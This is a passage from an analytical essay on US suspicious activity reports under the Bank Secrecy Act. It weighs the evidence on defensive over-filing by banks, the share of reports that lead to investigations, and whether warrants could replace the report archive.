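Real SARs probably lie between these extremes. A bank that files defensively has little reason to write that it believes the customer is innocent, because that would raise the question of why it filed and would look bad if the customer turned out to be a criminal. The narratives of weak and strong reports may therefore sound much the same. In Takáts's model, only investigating uses up the government's resources, but real investigators also spend time deciding which reports deserve attention, so a large enough number of reports can hide the important ones even if each report is clear.

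Takáts also assumes that the government deals with each report once, when it arrives. But a detective may find a SAR by searching for a name long after the bank filed it, as in the upholsterer's case, and thousands of reports about other people do not hinder that search. FinCEN also searches old reports for patterns. In September 2026 it published an analysis of investment scams that drew on 33,904 reports filed over more than two years, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Defensive filing therefore does the most harm to investigators who look through new reports for unknown suspects. It harms investigators who already have a name much less, and may even help them, though it reduces the privacy of innocent customers.

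The model also differs from practice in that the government fines the bank for each missed report it discovers. McGuireWoods' *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) quotes FinCEN's director as saying in 2014 that it took action "where we see pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a similar rule for banks, under which it would generally act only on "significant or systemic" failures. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, as Morrison Foerster note. If banks believed these statements, they would worry very little about a single missed report, and the expected fine in the model would be close to zero.

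Banks still have an incentive to file defensively, although it is weaker than it would be if every miss brought a fine. Takáts acknowledges that regulators officially punish poor procedures, but argues that they judge those procedures by whether the bank reported what later proved suspicious. The Canaccord and UBS cases fit this description, since FinCEN relied on missing or late reports as well as weak controls in both. A bank cannot know in advance which of its misses an examiner will count towards a systemic failure, and each report it files leaves one fewer that could be counted.

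Some banks also don't fit Takáts's description of the bank as an honest informant. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy, and FinCEN described the violations by Canaccord and UBS as willful. Becker's argument for severe penalties applies to a firm that knowingly ignores the law, because such a firm can be deterred, while the case for moderate fines applies to honest misjudgements. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a careful bank that reads about a $1.3 billion penalty may not be sure that an examiner would see its own mistakes as honest.

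The sudden jump from 18% to 100% of transfers is also a product of the model's simplicity. The signal has only two values, so a bank that lowers its standard at all must report everything. A real bank has many degrees of suspicion. As fines rose, it would first report its borderline cases, then weaker ones, and the average quality of its reports would decline gradually. Takáts extended the model to signals with many levels and found that a fee was generally necessary to reach the best outcome, which makes the fee more important than it is in the simple version.

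Finally, the amount of laundering in Takáts's model is fixed. Launderers do not move their money elsewhere when banks become more watchful, although Takáts counts deterrence as part of the value of a prosecution. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) presents a later model in which accurate reporting can conflict with deterrence. If criminals avoid banks that report freely, it may be worth accepting some loss of accuracy to deter them.

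Pressure on banks can also improve their reports, as it does in Takáts's own model when fines start out too low. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, not just more poor ones. The formulas cannot show whether American banks are above or below the upper limit, because nobody has a reliable count of how much laundering passes through banks undetected.

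## Is there evidence that banks over-report?

Some banks file reports that they consider unnecessary. American bankers have admitted this to government auditors, and reviewers in Britain have found reports that contain no real suspicion. It is much harder to say how common this is, because nobody knows which reported customers were innocent. Investigators look into only some of them, and a customer who is never prosecuted may still have laundered money.

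Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the quality of a report, such as:

- The risk score from 0 to 5 that Italy's FIU gives each report, and the score that the bank itself gives when it files. Gara and colleagues used both.
- The share of reports that the FIU dismisses, which dalla Pellegrina and colleagues used.
- The gap between the number of reports a bank files and the number that a statistical model predicts from its business and location. Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at ‘Crying Wolf’ from a Different Perspective*, took this approach to Italian banks.
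- Whether the text of a report meets the legal test for suspicion. This was the standard in the Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019), a review by the body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales.
- What bankers say about their own filing, as in GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

Whether a report is defensive depends on what the bank believed, and most of these do not measure that. A bank can sincerely suspect an innocent customer, or report a guilty one purely to protect itself. The bank's own risk score comes closest to recording what it believed, but the bank knows that the FIU will read the score. The statistical model cannot detect over-reporting if every bank does it, because none will stand out.

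### Inspections in Italy

If pressure makes banks over-report, an inspection should lead to more poor reports and few good ones. Gara and colleagues tested this with quarterly data on 736 Italian banks for 2012 and 2013, when the country's banks filed 112,674 reports. Inspectors from the Bank of Italy or the FIU visited 325 of the banks. After 192 of the inspections, the authorities took action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

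Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before the inspection and 40 afterwards. But a few large banks dominate these averages (the median bank filed two), and reporting might have risen anyway. Gara and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences. They measured the change in each inspected bank's reports from the quarter before its inspection to the quarter after, and subtracted the change over the same period at uninspected banks. This removes the effect of anything that affected all banks equally, such as a new type of fraud. In their preferred version, they also gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, location, transactions and past reporting.

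The table gives the preferred estimates. The percentages are the effect of an inspection divided by the average for all banks.

| Type of report | Average per bank per quarter | Effect of an inspection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 20.0 | +3.6 | +18% |
| Low score from the FIU (0–2) | 10.0 | +1.6 | +16% |
| High score from the FIU (3–5) | 10.0 | +1.7 | +17% |
| Low score from the bank (0–2) | 7.0 | +0.5 | +7% |
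| High score from the bank (3–5) | 12.9 | +2.2 | +17% |

Contrary to the crying-wolf prediction, reports with high FIU scores increased about as much as those with low ones. The share with high scores rose by three percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. The margin of error runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about nine, which rules out a large decline in quality but not a slight one.

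Most of the effect came from inspections that led to a reprimand or sanction. An inspection without either added about 1.2 reports a quarter, which could be due to chance, while a reprimand or sanction added a further four. High-scoring reports rose more than low-scoring ones after such action.

At least one bank behaved differently from the average. It filed 3,900 reports in a single quarter after its inspection. No bank in the sample filed more than 1,047 high-scoring reports in a quarter, so at least 2,853 of the 3,900 had low scores. This looks very much like over-reporting, although the bank may have been clearing a backlog.

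The banks' own scores improved more than the FIU's did. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have believed they were now finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to give that impression. Overall, banks gave high scores to 65% of their reports, while the FIU gave high scores to 50% of them. If banks also exaggerate the risk in their narratives, weak reports will be hard to pick out, as in Takáts's model.

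The study has some weaknesses. Inspectors did not choose banks at random, and the preferred estimates cover only the first quarter after an inspection. All four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy, two of them in its FIU, so their employer both inspected the banks and scored the reports. A high score also does not prove a crime. A later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), addressed this last problem by adding data on what investigators did with the reports. It found that the increase after inspections extended to reports that mattered to investigators. It also found some evidence that banks screened transactions better, as well as putting more effort into reporting.

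The larger limitation is that the study measures the effect of extra pressure, not how much defensive filing already existed. About half of all reports had low FIU scores, at both inspected and uninspected banks. The study also counted a letter of reprimand as action, so its results are a poor guide to how banks respond to a $1.3 billion penalty.

### Italy's 2009 reform

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about a slightly earlier period. In 2009 Italy replaced standard criteria for reporting with a "risk-based" approach, under which banks had to rely more on their own knowledge of their customers. Lawmakers hoped this would reduce false positives without letting many more launderers go unreported.

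In the researchers' model, a bank weighs the evidence for and against each transaction being money laundering and files a report if the balance exceeds a threshold. Deterrence depends on the gap between a launderer's chance of being reported and an innocent customer's, because a wider gap gives people more reason to stay honest. The threshold that gives the widest gap usually differs from the one that produces the fewest errors.

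Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of transactions are laundering and that a bank reports 84% of these and 16% of lawful transactions. It misclassifies 16% of all transactions. If it raises its reporting threshold slightly, it might report 79% of laundering and 12% of lawful transactions. The gap between the two reporting rates narrows from 68 points to 67, so laundering becomes a little more attractive and, in the model, rises to 11.3% of transactions. But the bank's error rate falls to about 13%, because most transactions are lawful and it now reports fewer of them. By this reasoning, a bank with many false positives might still deter laundering well.

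The researchers could not observe the banks' thresholds, so they estimated them from the number of reports per crime in each Italian province, treating more reports per crime as a sign of a lower threshold. On this measure the threshold fell every year from 2009 to 2012. They concluded that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence, which kept deterrence close to its maximum but produced more false positives. The FIU's dismissals seemed to confirm this, rising from 7.5% of the money laundering reports it analysed in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009.

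This is weaker evidence than the inspection study. The reform applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The measure of the threshold also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it counts a rise in reports per crime as a lower standard of evidence. Reports per crime would also rise if banks simply became better at spotting launderers.

The researchers also report their results inconsistently. In the text, they treat higher thresholds as associated with less police-recorded laundering, but their results table shows an association with more. They concluded that banks' thresholds were at or below the level that deters the most laundering, but under their own scheme, the table's result would mean that the thresholds were above it.

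The rise in dismissals did not last either. The rate fell to 13.1% in 2010, 4.0% in 2011 and 5.4% in 2012, ending up lower than before the reform. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall to a new computer system at the FIU. If changes at the FIU can halve the dismissal rate without any change in the banks' reports, the rate is not a reliable measure of how banks behave.

The two Italian studies also show that the estimated share of poor reports depends heavily on the proxy used for quality. The FIU dismissed about 5% of the reports it analysed in 2012, but it gave low risk scores to about half of those that banks filed in 2012 and 2013.

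### Reports that fell short of the legal test

The Law Commission's staff read 563 reports in which firms asked for consent to go ahead with a transaction. These were all the requests from five separate days. The staff also read a random sample of 100 ordinary reports. They checked each report against the English courts' definition of suspicion, "a possibility, which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist.

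Even by this low standard, 81 of the 563 requests (14%) and 13 of the 100 ordinary reports gave no adequate suspicion. The failure rate for requests ranged from 11% to 22% depending on the day. Because only 100 ordinary reports were sampled, their true failure rate could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. A stricter test that required objective grounds for suspicion would have excluded far more, since only 53% of the requests and 32% of the ordinary reports gave such grounds.

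Some of the reports are hard to defend. One bank asked the authorities for consent to a payment of less than £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam because the customer might buy lawful items that a drug user could use. The customer could not access the account until the authorities replied. At another large bank, one investigator closed an automated alert as not suspicious, but a second investigator reported it without adding any reason. A third firm reported a house purchase even though the customer had documented the source of the money. The firm had never handled a transfer from the country the money came from and filed out of caution.

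However, the 13% and 14% figures do not measure defensive filing. The Law Commission blamed confusion about the law as well as caution, which is understandable because individual staff can be prosecuted for failing to report. Some firms may have had good reason for suspicion but explained it badly, while a defensive report with a convincing narrative would have passed the test. The reviewers also did not have the police's view of which reports were useful.

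A report can be useless without being defensive, because the law may require a firm to file it. The law firm Dickson Minto told the Law Commission that almost all the reports it filed under one section of the law were, in its view, of no general use to the authorities, but that it was legally obliged to file them. An association of lawyers who specialise in the proceeds of crime said that firms must report a more than fanciful possibility of crime even when they believe the money is legitimate. If so, some British firms report customers they think are innocent because the law requires it. The same may be true of some American reports, since a bank must report certain transactions that it cannot explain even if nothing connects them to a crime.

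### What American bankers told auditors

The best direct evidence of defensive filing in the United States is fairly old and comes from a 2009 GAO report. GAO examined why filings by banks and credit unions had risen from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. It interviewed regulators, law enforcement agencies, the five banks that filed the most SARs and 15 other institutions selected at random. The interviewees most often attributed the increase to automated monitoring and public enforcement actions. Bankers also said they had filed reports they thought might be unnecessary because they feared examiners would criticize decisions not to file.

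The timing fits the enforcement explanation. In 2004 and 2005, the authorities took action against several institutions, with penalties and forfeitures of up to $40 million. According to figures GAO obtained, filings by banks and credit unions grew by only 5% in 2003, then by 32% in 2004 and 37% in 2005. Growth dropped below 10% in 2006. Other things also changed in those years. Regulators published their first joint examination manual in 2005, and more banks were using automated monitoring.

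Banks may file more reports after a penalty without the reports getting worse. GAO's interviewees said that the enforcement actions had led banks to look more closely at their customers, and in Italy similar pressure produced good reports as well as poor ones. GAO did not find that investigators were complaining of large numbers of weak reports after the penalties. Some teams of investigators had noticed better narratives from local banks after meeting the banks' staff. Regulators and some law enforcement officials told GAO that there was no way to tell what part of the increase, if any, was defensive.

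A comparison by Unger and van Waarden (2009) gives more reason for concern. As Gara and colleagues summarise it, reports became more informative in the Netherlands after the country adopted a risk-based approach, whereas in the United States only their number increased. Dutch supervisors relied more on educating banks, and American supervisors more on harsh sanctions. This is consistent with Takáts's argument for moderate fines, but the two countries' reporting rules differ too much for the comparison to show that sanctions caused the difference.

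### How much defensive filing is there?

The bankers' admissions and the British cases show that defensive filing happens, but they don't show how many of the 4.8 million American reports are defensive. The British failure rate suggests that reports with no apparent suspicion are a minority, but it leaves out defensive reports with better narratives. Italian banks gave low risk scores to about 35% of their own reports. That figure may be a closer measure of the banks' doubts, but a bank can properly report a small risk of a serious crime.

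A substantial minority of reports could therefore be defensive. These studies do not support the claim that most reports are, but they cannot rule it out for large American banks, which face much heavier penalties than the Italian banks did.

When launderers are rare, even a careful bank will have a low hit rate, so the same can be expected of its reports as of those cited by people who make the stronger claim, who often point out that few reports lead to a case. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of customers were launderers, the bank reported 2% of innocent customers, and 4% of its reports concerned a launderer. Suppose a more defensive bank reports 95% of launderers and 6% of innocent customers, but 1% of its customers are launderers. About 14% of its reports will concern a launderer. Its hit rate is more than three times the first bank's, even though it reports innocent customers at three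 times the rate.

The hit rate also depends on how many cases the police can take on. If they have time for only 100 cases a year and banks send twice as many good reports, the share that leads to a case will halve.

Banks' internal records would provide much better evidence. At the British bank where a second investigator overruled the first, the file showed that someone had examined the alert and found nothing suspicious. If a bank's files often showed that its staff had found an innocent explanation before it filed a report, that would be strong evidence of defensive filing, whatever the police did with the reports.

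## How often do reports lead to investigations?

SARs rarely start an investigation, but investigators often find one on file about a person they are already looking into. Supporters and critics of the BSA can therefore quote accurate figures that seem to contradict each other. Critics usually count the cases that began with a report, while supporters prefer to count the cases in which the suspect had a report on file, or the number of times officials searched the database.

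The report on the upholsterer shows how these counts differ. It did not start the drug case, because the detective who found it was already working on that case. An agency that counts reports on anyone involved would link it to the case, but an agency that counts only reports on the main suspect would not. The detective's search would add one to the number of searches whether or not it found anything.

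No count of how often reports lead to investigations covers the whole US government, because few agencies record what happens after they search the reports. The best figures come from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the division of the tax agency that investigates tax crimes and related offences such as money laundering.

### Reports that start a case

The IRS (2025) reports that the division opened 2,792 investigations in fiscal 2025. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7% of them began with a BSA filing. Of those that did, 89.3% began with a SAR, 9.2% with a CTR and 1.5% with a Form 8300, which ordinary businesses use to report cash payments above $10,000. Multiplying these percentages by the total gives about 327 investigations that began with a BSA filing, including about 292 that began with a SAR.

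| Investigation began with | Share of all new investigations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| A SAR | 10.4% | 292 |
| A CTR | 1.1% | 30 |
| A Form 8300 | 0.2% | 5 |
| Any BSA filing | 11.7% | 327 |

The figure for CTRs fits earlier data. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that an average of about 35 IRS-CI cases a year began with a CTR between fiscal 2020 and 2022. The annual report also lists 541 new investigations under the heading "Bank Secrecy Act". This is one of several overlapping categories of case, such as narcotics and identity theft, that don't indicate how a case began, so 541 is not the number of investigations that began with a report.

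Other American law enforcement agencies probably start a smaller share of their cases from SARs than IRS-CI does. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed staff at six federal agencies and found that those at IRS-CI used BSA reports to start investigations more than those at the other five. This is unsurprising, since nearly everything IRS-CI investigates involves money. But IRS-CI has only about 2,000 special agents, so its 292 cases must be a small part of the national total.

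The origin of a case can also be hard to establish. IRS-CI leads or takes part in SAR review teams in 94 federal court districts, according to an IRS press release (2026). The teams review the reports together and assign leads to the federal agency best placed to pursue them. If a team gives a lead to another agency, the resulting case should not appear among IRS-CI's 292. The FBI analyses all reports centrally and sends the results to its staff. Its officials told GAO that individual agents may not know how much a report contributed to their work.

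### The Cato Institute's estimate

The most widely quotable figure on the subject comes from Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimated that only about 275 investigations in fiscal 2025 originated from a BSA report, and concluded that Congress should end the BSA. Anthony (2026) repeated the figure to a House subcommittee ten days later. The estimate matches this calculation:

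2,631 × 11.7% × 89.3% ≈ 275.

The 2,631 is an assumed number of IRS-CI investigations. Anthony wrote that the IRS's data for 2025 were not yet available and averaged earlier years instead, but The Washington Times (2025) had reported the actual total of 2,792 the previous December. Using that total raises the result only to 292. Anthony also presents the result as the number of investigations that began with any BSA report, but the calculation counts only those that began with a SAR. This matters slightly more, since the number for all BSA reports is about 327.

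Anthony also misread the percentages. The text of the article attributes 11.7% of IRS investigations to SARs and 9.2% to CTRs, but the 11.7% covers every kind of BSA report, and the 9.2% is a share of that 11.7%. CTRs led to 30 investigations, whereas 9.2% of all investigations would be about 257. The mistake makes CTRs look far more productive than they are, which weakens Anthony's own case.

The comparison with 28.7 million reports is more misleading than any of these errors, because only 4.8 million of those reports are SARs. Three-quarters are CTRs, which require no suspicion, and another 1.8 million declare foreign bank accounts. Counting them all suggests that one report in 104,000 leads to an investigation. Comparing IRS-CI's 292 cases with SARs alone gives about one case for every 16,400 SARs.

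Even that ratio compares one agency's cases with reports available to hundreds of agencies. GAO counted 318 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies that could search FinCEN's database directly at the end of 2018. Using the ratio also means assuming that each case began with a single report from the same year, but an investigator may open a case after reading several reports, some of them years old.

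Anthony is still right that few reports start a case. If 1% of a year's SARs each started a separate investigation, American agencies would open 48,000 investigations from them, 164 times as many as IRS-CI did. That would be more than a third of the roughly 133,000 cases of all kinds for which law enforcement agencies searched FinCEN's database directly in 2018. The 133,000 excludes cases for which agencies searched only their own copies of the data, but the share of SARs that start an investigation still seems likely to be well below 1%.

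### Figures from Europe and from American banks

Europol, the European Union's police agency, produced a much higher figure in 2017. Investigators followed up about 10% of the almost one million reports the EU's FIUs received in 2014, a share that had hardly changed since 2006, according to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti money laundering framework trends developments and recommendations*. Europol's director called this consistency "the most surprising thing" about the analysis and urged banks to supply better data.

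The 10% figure is the share of reports that police followed up. Some of these may concern people the police already suspected, so the share that started a case may be lower. BusinessLive's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017) wrongly presents the figure as a share of all money laundering. Many reported transactions are innocent, and banks never report some of the criminal ones.

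The follow-up rate may also differ widely between countries. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands received over 65% of the reports. If police followed up 5% of the reports in those two countries and 20% everywhere else, the average would still be about 10%.

According to the UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report*, SARs accounted for 36% of the value of the assets that the authorities denied to criminals in the year to March 2023. Firms' requests for consent to a transaction are especially useful for denying assets, because they reach the authorities while the money is still in the account. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports that British firms filed 866,616 SARs in 2024–25, including 57,666 such requests, and that the value of assets denied reached a record £382.6 million. Some reports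 therefore have valuable results, but these sums do not show how many, because one large seizure could be worth more than thousands of small ones.

American banks have tried to measure how useful their reports are by counting how often investigators contacted them. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate on behalf of large banks in January 2018, said that the authorities followed up fewer than 10% of SARs in any way, and almost none in certain categories. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey from the same year, covered 19 large banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017. Among the banks that recorded inquiries from law enforcement, the median bank received inquiries about 4% of its SARs. The average for CTRs was 0.44%.

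The 4% figure measures contact with the bank, and investigators can use a report without making contact. A detective may use a SAR to find a suspect's account, or to rule somebody out, without calling the bank. An inquiry, on the other hand, may concern a case that was open long before the bank filed. The survey covered only members of a lobbying group that wanted to change the rules, and some of them kept no records of inquiries. It also predates the surge in filings between 2019 and 2022, so it is a poor guide to the share today.

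### Reports on people already under investigation

In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the investigations that IRS-CI opened had at least one BSA filing associated with their main subject. That is about 2,470 investigations, over seven times as many as began with a filing. The main subject had a SAR on file in 79.7% of new investigations and a CTR in 66.8%.

An investigation can count as linked to BSA data even if the filings contributed nothing to it. For example, the owner of a busy restaurant may appear in dozens of CTRs because the business takes a lot of cash. If IRS-CI later investigates the owner for claiming a false tax refund, those CTRs will link the case to BSA data. Interpreting the 88.6% therefore requires knowing what share of similar people who are not under investigation also have filings. Among business owners who handle cash, that share could be high.

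The share of investigations with a filing on the main subject varies with the crime. Between fiscal 2023 and 2025, IRS-CI opened 1,394 investigations into fraudulent refunds and similar false claims, and 99% of them had such a filing. The share was 63% for the 1,006 investigations of employment tax evasion. A bank may well notice a large, unexpected refund passing through an account, but an employer who pays workers off the books may do nothing that the bank can see.

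FinCEN also emphasises the results of these cases. Of the investigations that IRS-CI recommended for prosecution between fiscal 2023 and 2025, an average of 88.6% had a filing on the main subject, and those with a filing had a conviction rate of 98%. The comparable share with a filing for fiscal 2022 to 2024 was 87.3%, according to the IRS (2025). IRS-CI's overall conviction rate was lower, at 89% in fiscal 2025, but this is weak evidence that BSA data make a conviction more likely, because the IRS probably calculates the two rates differently. If both had the same basis, cases without a filing would have a conviction rate of only about 19%, which is hard to believe.

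The FBI's figures are more informative about the reports because they count reports as well as cases. FinCEN published them for five of the bureau's programs in fiscal 2025.

| FBI program | Subjects named in SARs | SARs naming them | Active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
| Organized crime and drug enforcement | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
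| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
| Transnational organized crime and foreign terrorist organizations | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |
| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |
| Total | 8,318 | 20,132 | not given |

These 20,132 SARs are about 0.4% of the 4.8 million that firms filed that year. The count may include a few reports twice, if they named subjects in more than one program. But it leaves out SARs linked to investigations by the rest of the FBI and all other agencies, as well as reports on people the FBI has yet to investigate. The share of all SARs that name someone under investigation somewhere in the country must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

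The FBI also arrested 5,957 people "tied to BSA Reports" and obtained convictions of 2,795. For the sake of argument, Anthony assumed that reports had prompted all the arrests and divided the arrests by 28.7 million reports to get a success rate of 0.02%. Dividing by SARs alone would give about 0.12%. Neither percentage means much, because "tied to" covers anything from a report that started a case to an old CTR that nobody used.

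### Searches and readers

Officials searched BSA data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, or about 13 searches for every SAR filed that year. Only 2.52 million of these searches used FinCEN's own search tool. The other 96% ran on the systems of federal agencies with integrated access to the data, where software can run searches in bulk. The FBI, for instance, told GAO that it checked the database every month for reports relevant to its open cases and emailed any results to the agents in charge.

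IRS-CI alone made more than 3.9 million searches, nearly 2,000 per special agent, and checked 94% of its cases against BSA data. Searching is evidently routine there, which suggests that agents find it worthwhile. But a routine search takes almost no effort, so the high number does not show that each search was worth much.

GAO's 2020 report is a better guide to what investigators gain. GAO sent a survey to 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security Investigations, IRS-CI, the Secret Service and federal prosecutors' offices. It asked about their work between 2015 and 2018, and about 57% replied. GAO estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations had used BSA reports for that work, as had 59% of those who started investigations. The share was 44% among those who worked on prosecutions, but some of them may not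 have known that a SAR had helped build their case, because investigators keep SARs confidential.

Use varied widely by type of crime. Of those who worked on fraud, 89% had used the reports, compared with 74% for drug trafficking and 27% for human trafficking. Reports can also save work by helping to rule out a suspect or narrow a case, and 61% of those who used them in investigations had at least occasionally found one that did. A count of cases started or convictions obtained would not capture this benefit.

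These percentages describe people, not cases or reports. An investigator who opened 20 cases in four years and consulted a SAR for only one of them would count as a user. So the 59% figure for using reports to start investigations is compatible with IRS-CI's finding that only 11.7% of cases began with a report.

In December 2019 FinCEN's director said that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. FinCEN can tell when a user of its system has viewed or downloaded a report, but a download does not prove that anyone read it. FBI officials told GAO that the bureau searched 100% of BSA reports electronically, but this does not mean that a person read each one.

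Law enforcement agencies access a far smaller share of CTRs. Firms filed more than 167 million CTRs between fiscal 2014 and 2023, and GAO found that agencies had accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal by the end of that period. For fiscal 2023 alone, GAO combined the portal's records with those of agencies' internal systems and found that agencies had accessed fewer than 3% of the decade's CTRs that year through either source.

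Access records can overstate or understate how many reports agencies read. A user of the portal can download up to 5,000 reports in one session, and IRS-CI's system records an access whenever an agent loads a page that includes a CTR, whether or not the agent looks at it. But a user can also read some details of a CTR in a list of search results without leaving any record. Agencies accessed 52% of the CTRs that named more than 50 people in fiscal 2023, compared with 2.3% of CTRs overall. The higher rate does not mean that those reports were unusually valuable, because a report with more names matches more searches. Some officials complained to GAO that such reports produced false matches and were hard to interpret.

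### What FinCEN's user surveys can show

FinCEN surveys users of its search tool as one way to measure the value of BSA data. About 1,400 users completed the survey in fiscal 2025. Of these, 91% said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime, 90% said the data helped identify new leads, and 86% said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination.

FinCEN warns in a footnote that response rates were below 80% and that it had not analysed how non-respondents differed from respondents. This could matter a great deal, because people who rarely use a database are probably less likely to answer a survey about it. If, hypothetically, half of the people surveyed had replied and only half of the others found the data valuable, the true figure would be about 70% instead of 91%. GAO's survey also had a modest response rate, so its estimates depend on similar assumptions,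 but GAO asked about specific tasks and alternatives as well as general satisfaction.

Anthony makes a different objection, that law enforcement will always value more information over less, especially when somebody else pays for it. This is a fair reason to distrust the answers about value. Anthony also claims, less persuasively, that the 86% who had opened an investigation or examination conflicts with IRS-CI's 11.7%. As with GAO's survey, the 86% is a share of users, while the 11.7% is a share of cases. FinCEN's respondents could also include bank regulators, whose examinations of banks are not criminal investigations.

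Even if everyone answered honestly, the surveys could not identify the reports that nobody needs, because their questions are about the data as a whole. An agent who finds ten helpful SARs will be satisfied with the database whether it contains a million other reports or a hundred million. GAO noted in 2024 that FinCEN relied on surveys and other measures, rather than its access records, to judge the usefulness of CTRs.

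### Why a success rate per report misleads

The share of SARs that counts as successful can be more than half or almost zero, depending on the definition.

| What happened to the SAR | Share of SARs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement reviewed it | at least 60% | FinCEN's director in 2019, cited by GAO |
| Law enforcement contacted the bank about it | 4% (median bank, 2017) | Bank Policy Institute |
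| It named a subject in one of five FBI programs | 0.4% (fiscal 2025) | FinCEN |
| It started an IRS-CI investigation | 0.006% (fiscal 2025) | IRS |

The last figure assumes one report per investigation, but investigators often use more than one. FinCEN gives awards each year to teams that made good use of BSA reports. For the fiscal 2025 awards, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions, which led to 96 convictions and the seizure of $1.1 billion. Investigators in those cases reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, an average of 437 per case.

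Agencies put these 37 cases forward because the reports had been so useful, yet dividing 37 cases by 16,172 reports gives a success rate of 0.23%. A large fraud may involve dozens of accounts at many banks, and investigators may need all the reports to reconstruct the scheme. If success is measured in cases per report, that investigation would count as one success and hundreds of failures.

Award cases are probably larger than most, and investigators no doubt reviewed some irrelevant reports, so it would be wrong to count all 16,172 reports as successes, or only 37. But the same arithmetic applies to ordinary cases. If a typical investigation drew on 20 reports, and each report was used in only one investigation, the number of cases could not exceed 5% of the number of reports, even if every report helped. One report can also help several investigations, and counting only the cases that began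 with a report leaves out that help too.

A better measure would be the share of reports that gave investigators something they needed, but no agency publishes it. The FBI's figure of 0.4% is too low as an estimate of that share, because it covers only one agency and one year. Law enforcement reviewed 60% of reports, but that figure is almost certainly too high, because many readers must have found nothing useful.

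### Could a warrant replace the archive?

Since most reports that help do so after an investigation has begun, Anthony argues that the government has no good reason to collect them in advance. The BSA rests on the idea that crime would otherwise go unnoticed, but investigators who already have a suspect can ask a court for a warrant to obtain that person's bank records. Anthony believes that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, requires them to do so, and that all 63.9 million searches should have needed a warrant. Anthony also recounts that William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, once asked what the FBI used the data for and was told that it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

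Investigators reply that they cannot obtain a suspect's records with only a name, because they must first know which bank holds the records. Officials told GAO that an investigator may need surveillance or informants to identify the bank, and then usually works with a prosecutor to obtain a subpoena. The records may reveal accounts at other banks, and each bank requires another subpoena. One official said that this process could take weeks or months. A SAR already identifies the bank, and the investigator can request the supporting documents without a subpoena. At least 74% of those who used BSA reports told GAO that they had no other source of the same information, or only a less efficient one.

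The IRS-CI chief, Guy Ficco, describes BSA data as "often the first signal that something isn't right". The division's figures give this limited support, since about 12% of its new investigations began with a SAR. In those cases, investigators could not have used a warrant instead, because they had no suspect to name in an application before the report arrived.

The government can also find accounts through section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, which lets FinCEN send banks the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. The banks must report any matches within 14 days. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per subject. A system that relied on warrants could use such requests to find the right banks, but it would be slower. In GAO's 2024 survey of law enforcement agencies,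 66% said they could have used these requests in place of CTRs, but only 25% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

A request of this kind also returns only the records a bank still has. Investigators value an archive partly because a report can become relevant years after it is filed, when the customer may have left the bank and the bank may have destroyed its records. The British system keeps reports available for the same purpose. The National Crime Agency, which houses the British FIU, sends the most sensitive SARs to investigators and makes most of the rest available to police forces.

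GAO's data on CTRs provide a rough test of how much value appears late. Agencies accessed 5.7% of CTRs through FinCEN's portal within three years of filing, 6.6% within five years and 7.6% within nine. These figures cover different filing years, but they suggest that about a quarter of the CTRs agencies open within nine years are first opened after the third. Some reports therefore become useful late, but more than 92% of CTRs had still not been opened through the portal after nine years. Late use is thus a much stronger reason to keep some reports than to collect all of them.

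SARs may remain useful months after they are filed, because they contain the bank's analysis, which a warrant could not obtain later. If the law did not require banks to look for suspicious activity, a bank might still have the upholsterer's deposit records, but it would probably not have compared them with earlier years or checked whether the foreign company traded in fabric. A detective who reads the SAR narrative months later may find the bank's explanation of why the payments made no sense more useful than the payment records.

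CTRs have no such narrative, so the argument for replacing them is stronger. An estimated 90% of the agencies in GAO's 2024 survey could have used SARs instead of CTRs, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency, compared with 51% for ordinary bank records. But a CTR requirement can produce useful leads even if nobody reads the CTRs. Many officials told GAO that the requirement pushes criminals into structuring, which banks may then report in SARs.

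## Why do banks seldom learn what became of a report?

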